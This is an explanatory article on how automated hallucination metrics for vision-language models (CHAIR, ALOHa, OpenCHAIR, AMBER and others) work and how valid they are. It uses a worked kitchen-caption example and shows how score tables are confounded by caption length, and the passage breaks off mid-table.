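# Validity of automated hallucination metrics for multimodal models

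## What a hallucination score is meant to measure

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text, such as a caption for a photograph or an answer to a question about it. A visual hallucination is a statement in the model's output that the image contradicts or does not support. A hallucination score is a number, usually computed by software, that is meant to measure how often a model makes such statements.

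Researchers use these scores to rank models and to judge whether a new method has made a model more faithful to its images. *RVSD* (2026), a proposal for reducing hallucination, still evaluates on the two best-known scores, CHAIR (2018) and POPE (2023), and calls them standard. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, finds that researchers have not settled on a single metric of faithfulness and report several side by side. Nearly all of this work concerns text that a model produces about an image. The survey by Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*, has the same scope and excludes models that generate pictures from text.

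*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023), which introduced POPE, describes the usual design of these models. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, an alignment network converts those into a form the language model can process, and the language model writes the text. Developers first train the encoder on images and the language model on text. They then train the combined system on pictures with captions, and finally on pictures with instructions and suitable answers.

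One source of hallucination is what the language model has learned about which words go together. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018), which introduced CHAIR, shows a picture that a captioning system described as a plate of food with broccoli and a fork, although there was no fork. A model given only the preceding words also predicted a fork, while a model given only the image predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. Li and colleagues found a similar effect in four vision-language models from 2023. In pictures with a dining table, on average 56 to 66% of the objects that a model wrongly named were among the ten that most often appear with a dining table in the data.

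### A kitchen and three captions

Take an invented photograph of a kitchen. A woman stands at a dining table with a red cup, a bowl and a chair. There is a window without a curtain, and there is no knife. Three models return three captions:

- Caption A: "A woman sits at a dining table with a blue cup, a bowl, a knife and a chair. There is a window with a curtain."
- Caption B: "A woman in a kitchen."
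- Caption C: "A woman stands at a dining table with a red cup and a bowl. There may be a knife, but I cannot tell."

Caption A sounds carefully observed, but a reader who cannot see the photograph cannot tell which parts are wrong. Caption B is safe but nearly useless. What Caption C states outright is correct, but it leaves out the chair and the window and mentions a knife that is not there.

People who depend on captions disagree about whether extra detail is worth the risk of errors. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) asked six blind Twitter users whether they preferred more information that was sometimes wrong or less information that was reliable. One participant wanted the detail so that he could decide for himself what to believe. Another preferred less information that she could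 rely on, and rated her trust in the captions at only 50%. Yet she would have retweeted a picture of Hillary Clinton walking onto a stage, posted from Clinton's account, as a photo of a skateboarder, even though the caption began with a low-confidence warning.

Newer models write longer and more fluent descriptions, but they are no easier to check. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) found that 15 blind and low-vision participants' ability to identify unreliable claims rose 4.9-fold when a system pointed out where several generated descriptions disagreed, compared with a single description.

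### Kinds of false statement

An object hallucination names something that is not in the image, like the knife and the curtain in caption A. An attribute hallucination gives a real object a wrong property, like the blue cup. A relation hallucination misstates how real objects are related, as a caption that put the bowl on the chair would. A count hallucination gives the wrong number of objects, as "two bowls" would. A model can also misread text in the image, and Chen and colleagues give the example of "6mg" read as "8mg".

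Misread text is a distinct case because a model can get a word right by guessing it instead of reading it. *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025) reports that models accurately read meaningful words in a scene but fail when meaningless strings of letters replace them, which suggests that the models were partly guessing likely words. Damaged or blurred documents leave even more room for guessing, and *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) presents a benchmark built around them.

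Papers draw the borders between these types differently. Bai and colleagues classify wrong counts as attribute errors, while Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Measurers*, group them with errors about whether objects exist. *HalLoc* (2025), a dataset that marks hallucinations word by word, treats an action by a single object as an attribute and an action between two objects as a relation. In caption A, "a woman sits" would then be an attribute error, but "sits at a dining table" could count as a relation error. *HalLoc* also excludes the properties of objects that do not exist, so "a sharp knife" would contain only an object hallucination. Anyone comparing attribute scores from two benchmarks needs to check such rules first.

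The definition of visual hallucination covers both content that contradicts the image and content that the image does not support, and the two differ in practice. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls an object hallucination intrinsic if the object is incorrect or definitely absent, and extrinsic if the image does not show whether it exists. The blue cup contradicts the photograph, whereas a mention of spoons in a closed drawer would be unsupported but might be true.

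*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that any definition has to specify a reference world that decides what is true, the part of that world the model can see, and a rule for conflicts between sources. In the kitchen example, the reference world is the scene in the photograph. If a user asks why the woman is holding a knife when the image shows that she isn't, the conflict rule should favor the image over the question. Automatic scoring software rarely has access to the scene, so it uses ground truth, meaning the labels or descriptions that people have written for the image. Where those are incomplete, a true statement can count as a hallucination.

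### What a caption leaves out or leaves open

An omission is something in the image that is relevant to the request but missing from the answer. Chen and colleagues count omissions among the errors of image descriptions, and give the example of a medication description that leaves out the warning label. Most research on hallucination scores does not count them. Rohrbach and colleagues grant that missing an important object is also a failure, but they argue that captions are summaries and aren't expected to list everything. They also cite a contest in describing film clips in which human judges cared more about correctness than specificity. Bai and colleagues cite the same evidence as a reason for the field's limited interest in coverage. Ignoring omissions is reasonable for one-sentence captions, but the case for it seems weaker for the paragraph-long descriptions that people now request,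 which may leave out information they needed.

Precision and recall separate the two concerns:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct claims in the answer}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{relevant facts in the image that the answer states}}{\text{all relevant facts in the image}}$$

A hallucination rate is one minus precision. It depends only on the claims a model makes, so a model can lower it by making fewer risky ones. Recall, also called coverage, is harder to compute because someone has to decide what in the image is worth mentioning. In practice it is usually the share of an image's labelled objects that the caption names. Some researchers therefore report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low when either is low. *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) explains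 that without F1, a model that hallucinates less looks the same as one that under-describes the image.

In caption C, the model hedges its claim about the knife by marking it as uncertain. *ALOHa* (2024), which introduced a hallucination metric based on a language model, does not penalise a caption for objects that the caption marks as uncertain. The skateboarder case suggests that readers may not discount such objects. MacLeod and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment on 100 blind and visually impaired people. When a caption fitted badly with the tweet around it, people trusted it less if the hedge stressed the chance of error ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong") than if it stressed the chance of being right, though the gap was small (1.8 against 2.0 on a three-point scale).

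A model abstains when it declines to answer because the evidence is insufficient. For example, a model that is asked what is in a closed drawer abstains correctly if it replies that the photograph does not show the contents. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) contrasts abstaining with fabricating an answer, and *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) treats the decision whether to answer as separate from the content of the answer. A score based only on false statements rewards every abstention, including a refusal to name the colour of a cup in plain view.

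### The metrics and the images behind them

Most hallucination counts come from three families of metric. CHAIR and similar metrics extract the objects named in a caption and compare them with a list of what the image contains. POPE and similar metrics check the model's answers to yes/no questions, such as "Is there a knife in the image?" The third family uses an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answer with or without access to the image.

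Many of these benchmarks draw on *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014), a dataset of 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes. Paid workers outlined 2.5 million objects in the photographs and wrote five captions for each image. The researchers limited the categories from the start to countable things, excluding "stuff" with no clear boundaries, such as sky and grass. They planned 91 categories and released labels for 80. The omitted categories included windows, doors, mirrors and street signs, which were ambiguous and hard to label, and plates, which workers confused with bowls.

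In the kitchen example, MSCOCO's categories cover the woman (as "person"), the dining table, the cup, the bowl, the chair and the absent knife, but not the window or the curtain. The curtain was not even among the 272 candidates from which the researchers chose the categories.

The labelling was careful within the 80 categories. Eight workers looked at each image, a category advanced to the next stage if any of them marked it, and later stages removed false alarms. Lin and colleagues estimate that this caught over 99% of the categories present. They also report that even expert annotators often disagreed about whether an object was there, because the image was unclear or because they defined the category differently.

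### Testing the test

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists, who study traits such as intelligence and personality that nobody can measure directly, use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test's results support claims about the thing it is named after. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the construct validity of 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. They separate the phenomenon (here, visual hallucination) from the task that stands in for it (such as captioning) and from the metric that scores the task. Only 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Where articles defined their phenomenon, 47.8% of the definitions were contested.

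Yan and colleagues turned the psychologists' approach into four checks for hallucination benchmarks. Three of them rest on the Pearson correlation coefficient. Let $S$ be the scores that a set of models gets on a benchmark and $S'$ the scores of the same models on some second measurement. Then

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S, S')}{\sigma_S\,\sigma_{S'}}$$

where the covariance on top is positive if models that are above average on one measurement tend to be above average on the other, and the standard deviations below scale the result to lie between −1 and 1. A value of 1 means that the points fall on a rising straight line, and 0 means no linear relation.

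Reliability is the consistency of a test. For test-retest reliability, $S'$ comes from running the same benchmark again with different random seeds. For reliability under rewording, which psychologists call parallel-forms reliability, $S'$ comes from an equivalent version of the benchmark. To make one, Yan and colleagues negated yes/no questions, reversing the correct answers, and replaced "Describe the image." with "Provide a description of the image." Scores on a good test should hardly change under either modification.

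Content validity, in their version, means that the items and labels are right. People inspect a sample of $N$ items, check each answer key against its image, and report the valid share, $N_{\text{valid}}/N$. Bean and colleagues use the term more broadly, to mean that a test covers all the important aspects of its phenomenon. A benchmark with questions only about objects, and every label correct, would score 1 on the narrow definition even though it contains nothing about colours, counts or relations.

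Criterion validity is how closely a metric's results follow a trusted standard, which here is human judgement. Annotators look at the image and mark whether each response contains something inconsistent with it, and their results become $S'$. This is the most direct check of the four and the most expensive, so Yan and colleagues ran it on random samples. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a related idea, convergent validity, which means that benchmarks said to measure the same ability should show some agreement in their scores.

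Two runs of a metric can correlate perfectly and still give different hallucination rates. Suppose three models have rates of 10, 20 and 30% on a first run and 15, 25 and 35% on a second. The correlation is exactly 1, although every rate went up by five points. The increase doesn't change how the models rank, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether a particular model hallucinates in 10% or 15% of its answers. A high correlation is also easier to reach with a mix of very weak and fairly strong models than with models that perform similarly. Yan and colleagues used 20 versions of nine open models, all from around 2023, so their coefficients may not hold for other sets of models.

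Passing one check does not guarantee passing the others. A script that counted the words in each caption and reported the total as a hallucination score would have perfect test-retest reliability if the models' outputs were held fixed. Yan and colleagues note that longer responses tend to contain more hallucinations, so the word count might also correlate fairly well with human ratings. But the script would not use the image at all, and a developer could improve the score by making the model write shorter captions.

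## Counting named objects against a fixed list

CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) is a script that picks the object words out of a caption and compares them with a list of the objects in the photograph. Rohrbach and colleagues designed it in 2018 for one-sentence captions of MSCOCO photographs. Researchers now also use it on paragraph-long descriptions from vision-language models.

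### How the script works

The script handles each caption in four steps:

1. It splits the caption into words and turns plurals into singulars, so "cups" becomes "cup".
2. It looks up each word in a table of synonyms for the 80 MSCOCO categories. "Player", for instance, becomes "person". It ignores words that are not in the table, and it treats some pairs of words as one name, so that a "hot dog" does not count as a dog.
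3. It assembles a reference list for the image. This contains the categories that MSCOCO's workers outlined in the photograph, plus any categories that the same lookup finds in the captions people wrote for it.
4. It marks an object mention as hallucinated if the category is not on the reference list.

The synonym table is necessary because people and models name things at different levels of detail. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) gives the example of "puppy", "chihuahua" and "poodle", which all map to "dog". Without the mapping, the metric would count a model's "dog" as an error whenever the reference caption said only "puppy".

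The reference list needs both object labels and captions, because Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either alone gave hallucination rates that were too high. MSCOCO's workers outlined dining tables but not coffee tables or side tables, while caption writers called all of them "table". The caption writers also often left out objects that the workers had outlined.

The script then reports two rates, and lower is better for both:

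$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated object mentions}}{\text{all object mentions}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with at least one hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

The procedure has hardly changed since. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce hallucination, uses the official synonym table and the combined reference list on 500 MSCOCO images. It also reports recall, calculated over all images together.

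### The kitchen captions, scored

For the invented kitchen photograph, the reference list contains a person, a dining table, a cup, a bowl and a chair. The three captions score as follows:

| Caption | Objects the script counts | Hallucinated | CHAIRi | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (detailed, with errors) | person, dining table, cup, bowl, knife, chair | knife | 1/6 (16.7%) | 5/5 |
| B ("A woman in a kitchen.") | person | none | 0 | 1/5 |
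| C (accurate, hedged knife) | person, dining table, cup, bowl, knife | knife | 1/5 (20%) | 4/5 |

Two of the three captions contain a hallucinated object, so CHAIRs is 66.7%. Across all three captions, 2 of the 12 object mentions are hallucinated, so CHAIRi is 16.7%.

CHAIR catches one of the four errors in caption A. It misses that the woman is not sitting and the cup is not blue because "sits" and "blue" are not object words, and it misses the curtain because that object isn't in the table. Caption C contains no outright false statement, yet it scores worse than caption A. The script ignores the words "there may be", and it divides the same single error by fewer mentions because caption C leaves out the chair. Caption B gets a perfect CHAIR score, but its recall is 1/5.

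### What the 2018 study found

Rohrbach and colleagues tested captioning systems that wrote sentences of about nine words. Depending on the system, 7.4% to 17.7% of captions for the standard test images named at least one absent object. The dining table was the most frequent hallucination for nearly every system. Some of those tables may have been in the photographs, because the word "table" counts as an error when a photograph shows a coffee table that no reference caption mentions.

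Existing metrics did not penalise hallucination enough, which was the main reason for a new one. Developers at the time relied on scores such as CIDEr, METEOR and SPICE, which measure how closely a caption resembles human-written captions of the same image. A caption that gets most of its words right can score well on these even if it names something that isn't in the image. When developers trained a system called TopDown specifically to raise its CIDEr score, the score rose from 107.6 to 117.2, but the share of captions with a hallucinated object also rose, from 8.4% to 13.6%. For a simpler system called FC, however, the share fell slightly after the same kind of training, from 15.4% to 14.4%.

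The paper also compared CHAIR with human judgment. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated captions by five systems for 500 images, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), with three workers for each image. For every image, the researchers computed the Pearson correlation between the human ratings and an automatic score across the five captions, and then averaged over the images. They did this for each older metric alone and again after adding 1 − CHAIR to it:

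| Correlation with human ratings | METEOR | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older metric alone | 0.269 | 0.282 | 0.248 |
| With 1 − CHAIRs added | 0.299 | 0.321 | 0.277 |
| With 1 − CHAIRi added | 0.304 | 0.322 | 0.281 |

The correlations all rose by 0.03 to 0.04, so CHAIR carries some information about human preference that the older metrics lack. But the workers rated how much they liked each caption, not whether it contained hallucinations, and the paper gives no correlation for CHAIR alone. The experiment is therefore a reasonable argument for reporting CHAIR alongside the other metrics, but weak evidence of its criterion validity as a hallucination score.

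### Where word matching goes wrong

The most obvious gap is that CHAIR ignores objects outside its 80 categories. *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations* (Ben-Kish, Yanuka et al., 2023) points out that even shoes and guitars are missing. A model can therefore mention guitars that aren't in the photographs without affecting its CHAIR score.

The synonym table causes a different kind of miss by merging things a person would keep apart. Ben-Kish and colleagues show an image of a goose that a model called a duck. Both words map to "bird", so the script accepts the caption. It also accepts "man" for a picture of a child, since both map to "person".

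The script also makes the opposite error, counting objects that the caption never mentioned. *CLOSE* (2026), which proposes a way to detect hallucinations, found that the most frequent false matches were "orange" as a colour, "tie" as a verb, and "seated", which the script shortens to "seat" and counts as a chair. The paper's filter removed 232 such matches from captions by two open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Claude Opus 5.5 read the sentences without the images and judged that 221 of the words did not refer to the object and that 7 more were negations, such as a statement that there is no dog. This confirms that the filter was accurate, but it doesn't show what share of all CHAIR errors are false, because the check covered only the matches that the filter had removed.

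A false match can also improve a model's score. If caption B read "A woman seated in a kitchen", the script would credit it with naming the chair in the photograph.

The script also ignores context. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a caption saying that an empty park "looks like a great place for people to enjoy a sunny afternoon". CHAIR counts the people as a hallucination. It also can't tell two objects of the same kind apart, so a caption that describes two people in a photograph of one gets no penalty. The researchers dropped every instance of "orange" from their analyses because of the colour problem. Their conclusions were the same with and without it, which suggests that this fault does not seriously affect most comparisons.

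### Repeated mentions

Long descriptions tend to name the same object several times, and CHAIRi counts each mention separately. Suppose caption A continued, "The woman is looking at the cup. The chair is next to the woman." This adds four correct mentions but no new objects. CHAIRi falls from 1/6 to 1/10, although the caption still names six different objects, one of which isn't in the image.

Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, measured how common this is with LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, and four versions of it that other researchers had trained to hallucinate less. On 500 MSCOCO images, between 57 and 65% of object mentions repeated a category that the same caption had already named. Lee therefore also computed a rate that counts each category once per caption:

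| Model | CHAIRi | Hallucination rate over distinct objects |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.39% | 26.4% |
| HA-DPO | 12.07% | 21.5% |
| CSR | 5.49% | 11.4% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.90% | 7.3% |
| RLAIF-V | 3.39% | 7.4% |

For the original model, more than a quarter of the distinct objects were wrong, compared with about a seventh of the mentions. The rate over mentions is lower because the model repeated real objects more often than invented ones. Which model scores best also depends on the rate used. RLAIF-V has the lower CHAIRi, while CHAIR-DPO has the lower rate over distinct objects, but only by 0.1 points, which is far too small a difference to show that it is better.

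Lee found a larger disagreement between CHAIRi and CHAIRs. A fifth version of the model, POVID, looked slightly better than the original on CHAIRi (13.67% against 14.39%), though the difference is small enough to be chance. It looked clearly worse on CHAIRs, with 58.0% of its captions containing a hallucinated object, compared with 47.2% for the original.

### ALOHa: matching by meaning

*Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025) discusses two caption metrics designed specifically for hallucination, CHAIR and ALOHa. ALOHa replaces CHAIR's fixed list with a language model that extracts the visible objects and their adjectives from the caption. The language model does the same for the reference captions, and an object detector adds the objects it detects in the image.

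Next, software converts each object name into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that names with similar meanings get similar numbers. It computes a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair of a caption object and a reference object. The Hungarian method, a standard algorithm for assignment problems, then pairs the objects one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. An object's score is its similarity to its partner, and the caption's score is that of its worst object:

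$$\text{ALOHa} = \min_{c\,\in\,\text{caption objects}} \text{similarity}(c, \text{partner of } c)$$

A low score indicates a probable hallucination. Replacing "dog" with "wolf" lowers the score less than replacing it with "potato". Omitting an adjective is not penalized, but using a wrong one is. If the reference says "white shirt", then "shirt" loses no points and "purple shirt" does. Repeating an object has no effect because the software removes duplicates first.

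In the kitchen example, *ALOHa* could penalise caption A for the knife, the curtain and the blue cup, but not for "sits". It might also wrongly penalise the window. Its detector was trained on MSCOCO, which has no label for windows, so the window probably gets a good match only if a reference caption mentions it. A larger vocabulary therefore brings a new risk that the metric will treat a real object as hallucinated because the detector has no label for it and the reference captions omit it.

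The paper reports that *ALOHa* finds 13.6% more hallucinated objects than CHAIR on HAT, a set of 490 captions in which experts marked the errors, and 30.8% more on captions of images from nocaps, a dataset with many objects outside MSCOCO's categories. These are differences in percentage points. The underlying measure takes captions that contain a hallucination and asks how often the metric points to a wrong object:

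| Test set | CHAIR | *ALOHa* |
|---|---|---|
| HAT (errors marked by experts) | 6.7% | 20.3% |
| nocaps-FOIL (one object swapped, broad vocabulary) | 14.4% | 45.2% |
| FOIL (one object swapped, MSCOCO objects only) | 79.0% | 40.0% |

ALOHa triples CHAIR's score on both HAT and nocaps-FOIL, but it still misses the error in four out of five HAT captions, partly because HAT includes wrong verbs and relations, which neither metric can detect. CHAIR scores almost twice as high as ALOHa on FOIL, where every swapped object belongs to one of MSCOCO's 80 categories. The *ALOHa* paper rightly calls this a best case for CHAIR, but it is also the normal case for anyone who only needs to check those categories.

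*ALOHa* also depends on the language model that processes the captions. The paper used GPT-3.5, which OpenAI could change or withdraw, and notes that outputs can vary slightly between identical runs. With Koala, an open model from 2023, *ALOHa*'s average precision at separating captions with hallucinations from those without fell from 48.6 to 38.7, which removed most of its advantage over CHAIR (36.9). Open models have improved a lot since, so the drop would probably be smaller today. Even so, two *ALOHa* scores are comparable only if the same language model was used for both.

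### OpenCHAIR: asking a language model about each object

Ben-Kish and colleagues instead built a benchmark, OpenCHAIR, from new images. They had the language model Llama 2 write captions full of unusual objects, used Stable Diffusion XL to generate images from them, and removed about 3% of the results by hand. The benchmark covers about 2,400 types of object, including tricycles, charcoal and pine cones.

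To score a model, software extracts the concrete nouns from the model's description of an image. For each noun, it prompts a separate language model with the caption used to generate the image and the question of whether the image contains that object. "No" counts as a hallucination and "yes" as a real object. The software discards any other answers, which made up less than 2% of the total. The score is the share of the remaining objects that were counted as hallucinations. *AdaIAT* (2026) still uses this metric, on 2,000 of the generated images.

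A comparison by Ben-Kish and colleagues shows why a wider vocabulary matters. TLC-A chooses between candidate captions according to the model's confidence in words for MSCOCO objects. It lowered the CHAIRi of the captioning model BLIP-Large from 2.3% to 1.9%, but the OpenCHAIR score stayed at 19.2%. BLIP-2 showed the same pattern. The method reduced errors on the listed objects but apparently not on others.

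The researchers also checked both metrics by hand, on 428 objects from each of four captioning models. They report balanced accuracy, the average of two shares: the hallucinated objects that the metric flags and the real objects that it accepts. OpenCHAIR reached 0.93 to 0.95, and CHAIR 0.77 to 0.90. The counts in the paper's appendix, added up over the four models, give a more mixed picture:

| | CHAIR | OpenCHAIR |
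|---|---|---|
| Objects checked | 1,712 | 1,712 |
| Hallucinated, according to people | 45 | 199 |
| Hallucinated objects that the metric missed | 14 | 2 |
| Real objects that the metric flagged | 8 | 167 |
| Hallucination rate, according to the metric | 2.3% | 21.3% |
| Hallucination rate, according to people | 2.6% | 11.6% |

OpenCHAIR misses almost no hallucinated objects, but 167 of the 364 objects it flagged were in the image. These false alarms occur because the caption used to generate an image doesn't list everything that ends up in it, a trade-off Ben-Kish and colleagues acknowledge. The metric wrongly flags only 11% of real objects, but real objects are so much more numerous than hallucinated ones that these errors nearly double the reported hallucination rate, which balanced accuracy doesn't show. CHAIR missed almost a third of the hallucinations within its narrow scope, but its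 overall rate was close to the one from human judgments because it raised few false alarms.

The false alarms did less harm to the ranking of models. Each of the four models had between 36 and 45 false alarms, and OpenCHAIR ranked the models in the same order as the human count. An OpenCHAIR score of 20% is therefore poor evidence that a fifth of a model's objects are hallucinated, but comparing scores may still show which of two models hallucinates more. It is less clear whether the ranking holds for photographs, since models may behave differently on generated images.

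*OVFact* (Wysoczańska, Buch and colleagues, 2025) uses visual tools to look for the described objects in the image itself, without reference captions. The paper reports better agreement with human judgments on long captions. The method avoids the problem of incomplete references, but any mistakes by the visual tools affect the score.

### AMBER: a longer list

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a longer fixed list in *AMBER*. They collected 1,004 images from the photo site Unsplash and a part of MSCOCO with no public labels, to reduce the chance that models had trained on them. Annotators labelled all visible objects in each image, including backgrounds such as the floor, across 337 categories. They also listed absent objects that a model was likely to hallucinate.

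Each model receives the prompt "Describe this image." Software extracts the nouns from the answer and keeps those that appear somewhere in AMBER's full list of objects. Call these $R'$, the objects labelled in the image $A$, and the likely imagined ones $H$. Then

$$\text{CHAIR} = 1 - \frac{|R' \cap A|}{|R'|}, \qquad \text{Cover} = \frac{|R' \cap A|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{Cog} = \frac{|R' \cap H|}{|R'|}$$

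Cover is another name for recall, and Cog measures how often a model makes the mistakes people expected. Hal, a fourth score similar to CHAIRs, is the share of answers with at least one hallucinated object.

In the kitchen example, suppose the labels include the window, and "knife" and "curtain" appear in AMBER's full list. The metric now counts eight objects in Caption A, two of them absent, for a score of 25%. Caption C stays at 20%, so their ranking reverses only because the list is longer.

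AMBER's CHAIR score also differs from the 2018 CHAIRi score because AMBER computes a rate for each answer and takes the mean, whereas CHAIRi pools all mentions. With the original 80 categories, the three kitchen captions have a pooled rate of 16.7% and a mean of 12.2%. The mean is lower because caption B's single correct mention counts as much as all the mentions in caption A.

Wang and colleagues tested nine models from 2023, and these five show how far the scores can diverge:

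| Model | CHAIR (lower is better) | Cover (higher is better) | Hal (lower is better) | Cog (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 4.6 | 67.1 | 30.7 | 2.6 |
| Qwen-VL | 5.5 | 49.4 | 23.6 | 1.9 |
| CogVLM | 5.6 | 57.2 | 23.6 | 1.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.8 | 51.0 | 36.4 | 4.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 13.6 | 63.0 | 65.3 | 11.3 |

GPT-4V had the lowest share of wrong objects and the best coverage, but more of its answers contained an error than Qwen-VL's or CogVLM's. A model that names more objects has more chances to get one wrong. Which model hallucinates least depends on whether a user cares about the accuracy of the average statement or about a fully correct answer.

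The longer list does not solve the problems of word matching. Wang and colleagues warn that their software can also count the colour orange as a fruit, and may count "water" in "water bottle" as a separate object. They chose images with clear content and discarded those too hard to label, so the scores may overstate how well models do on cluttered or blurry photographs. AMBER tests attributes and relations only through yes/no questions, so its caption scores would still miss the blue cup.

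### Why researchers still use CHAIR

CHAIR costs almost nothing to run and needs no language model. It shows which word caused each error, so readers can check a result against the flagged sentences. It also returns the same numbers for the same captions. Lee's separate version of the scorer matched the public script for every model tested, and the two differed by at most 0.08 points on captions to which Lee had added sentences. A newer release of a text-processing library split one caption differently, which changed one rate from 21.64% to 21.69%. AMBER's caption scores share most of these advantages, while *ALOHa* and OpenCHAIR partly give them up for a wider vocabulary.

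The choice of images matters far more than the software. Researchers usually draw 500 photographs at random, and they don't all draw the same ones. Lee scored LLaVA-1.5-7B on two such sets with the same prompt, and the share of captions with a hallucinated object was 47.2% on one and 55.2% on the other. With 500 captions, sampling alone gives a rate near 50% a margin of error of about four points in either direction. If two papers drew different images, a gap of two or three points between their CHAIRs scores is no evidence that one model hallucinates less.

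## Checking whether a lower score comes from saying less

A model that names fewer objects has fewer chances to name a wrong one, which can lower its CHAIR score. The gap between two models' scores can therefore be far too large to be due to chance and still show little about how accurately either model describes images. Researchers have several methods for estimating how much of an improvement comes from naming fewer objects, and these methods can give very different results for the same model.

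### What one more object does to the score

Suppose a model's captions contain $m$ object mentions, of which $h$ are wrong, so that CHAIRi is $h/m$. The model then names one more object, which has a probability $q$ of being wrong. The expected change in the score is

$$\frac{h+q}{m+1}-\frac{h}{m}=\frac{q-h/m}{m+1}$$

The expected score falls only if $q$ is below $h/m$, so the new mention has to be less likely to be wrong than the average existing mention. In Lee's tests, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a CHAIRi of 14.39%, so naming an object that has an 80% chance of being in the picture makes its expected score worse, although many readers would want to hear about that object. The threshold also gets stricter as the score improves. For RLAIF-V, the trained version with a CHAIRi of 3.39%, an extra object lowers the expected score only if it has a more than 96.6% chance of being in the picture.

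CHAIRs penalizes extra mentions even more heavily. An extra mention makes a caption with no wrong objects count as wrong with probability $q$, and a caption that already contains a wrong object stays wrong. Extra mentions can therefore never lower CHAIRs, and a model can get a perfect score by naming no objects.

Recall and F1 make this strategy visible. For the three kitchen captions, with CHAIR's list of objects, they come out as follows:

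| Caption | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (detailed, with errors) | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.91 |
| B ("A woman in a kitchen.") | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| C (accurate, hedged knife) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Caption B drops from first place to last. But F1 uses the same list as CHAIR, so the blue cup, the curtain and the wrong posture still don't lower caption A's score.

F1 has an odd incentive of its own. Count each object once, and let $c$ be the number of correct objects in the caption, $m$ the number it names and $n$ the number labelled in the image. Then F1 is $2c/(m+n)$, and naming one more object that has a probability $p$ of being right raises the expected F1 whenever

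$$p > \frac{c}{m+n} = \frac{\text{F1}}{2}$$

For caption C the threshold is 40%, so a guess can improve F1 even if it is more likely to be wrong than right. The same guess would make CHAIRi worse for any model that gets most of its objects right.

### The same request in other words

Nobody has to retrain a model to shorten its captions, because a small change in the request can do it by accident. Yan and colleagues asked their 20 versions of older open models to "Describe the image." and then to "Provide a description of the image." Four of the models changed like this on AMBER's caption task:

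| Model | Words per caption | AMBER CHAIR |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-Flan-T5-XXL | 105 → 10 | 15.1% → 3.7% |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 81 → 11 | 8.5% → 3.1% |
| InternLM-XComposer-VL-7B | 56 → 23 | 10.9% → 4.4% |
| Otter | 47 → 63 | 10.2% → 12.8% |

Otter hallucinates less than InstructBLIP-Flan-T5-XXL with the first wording, but its rate is more than three times as high with the second. OpenCHAIR, which has a much wider vocabulary, has the same problem. InstructBLIP-Flan-T5-XXL's score on it fell from 52.5% to 26.1% when its captions shrank from 103 words to 10.

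The correlations across all 20 versions are a better guide to the typical case than these four models. The correlation between scores from the two wordings was 0.53 for AMBER's caption score and 0.55 for OpenCHAIR. When Yan and colleagues repeated the same wording with a different random seed, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.99. A caption benchmark can therefore look very reliable when it is only rerun with one prompt.

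Explicitly asking for a short caption can have an even larger effect. Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) report in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* that 3.1% of InstructBLIP's captions named an absent object when the prompt asked for a short caption, compared with 60.9% when it asked for a detailed description. For mPLUG-Owl, the figures were 60.6% and 71.4%. The gap between the two models was therefore 10.5 percentage points on detailed descriptions and 57.5 on short captions.

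### Comparing captions of the same length

In *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models 25 different instructions to describe the same 256 MSCOCO images. One instruction produced descriptions averaging 11 words from one model and 97 from another. Within each model, hallucination increased nearly linearly with the average length of the descriptions each instruction produced. The correlation between average length and CHAIRs was at least 0.91 for every model, and for CHAIRi it ranged from 0.75 to 0.99.

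Their method, LeHaCE, fits a line to the 25 points for each model:

$$\text{hallucination rate}(\ell) = \alpha + \beta\,\ell$$

where $\ell$ is the average length in words. Researchers can then read off every model's rate at the same length and also compare the slopes $\beta$, which give the increase for each additional word. Two of the models show why one length is not enough:

| CHAIRs at | 20 words | 40 words | 60 words | 80 words | Slope (points per word) |
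|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 5.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% | 37.5% | 0.53 |
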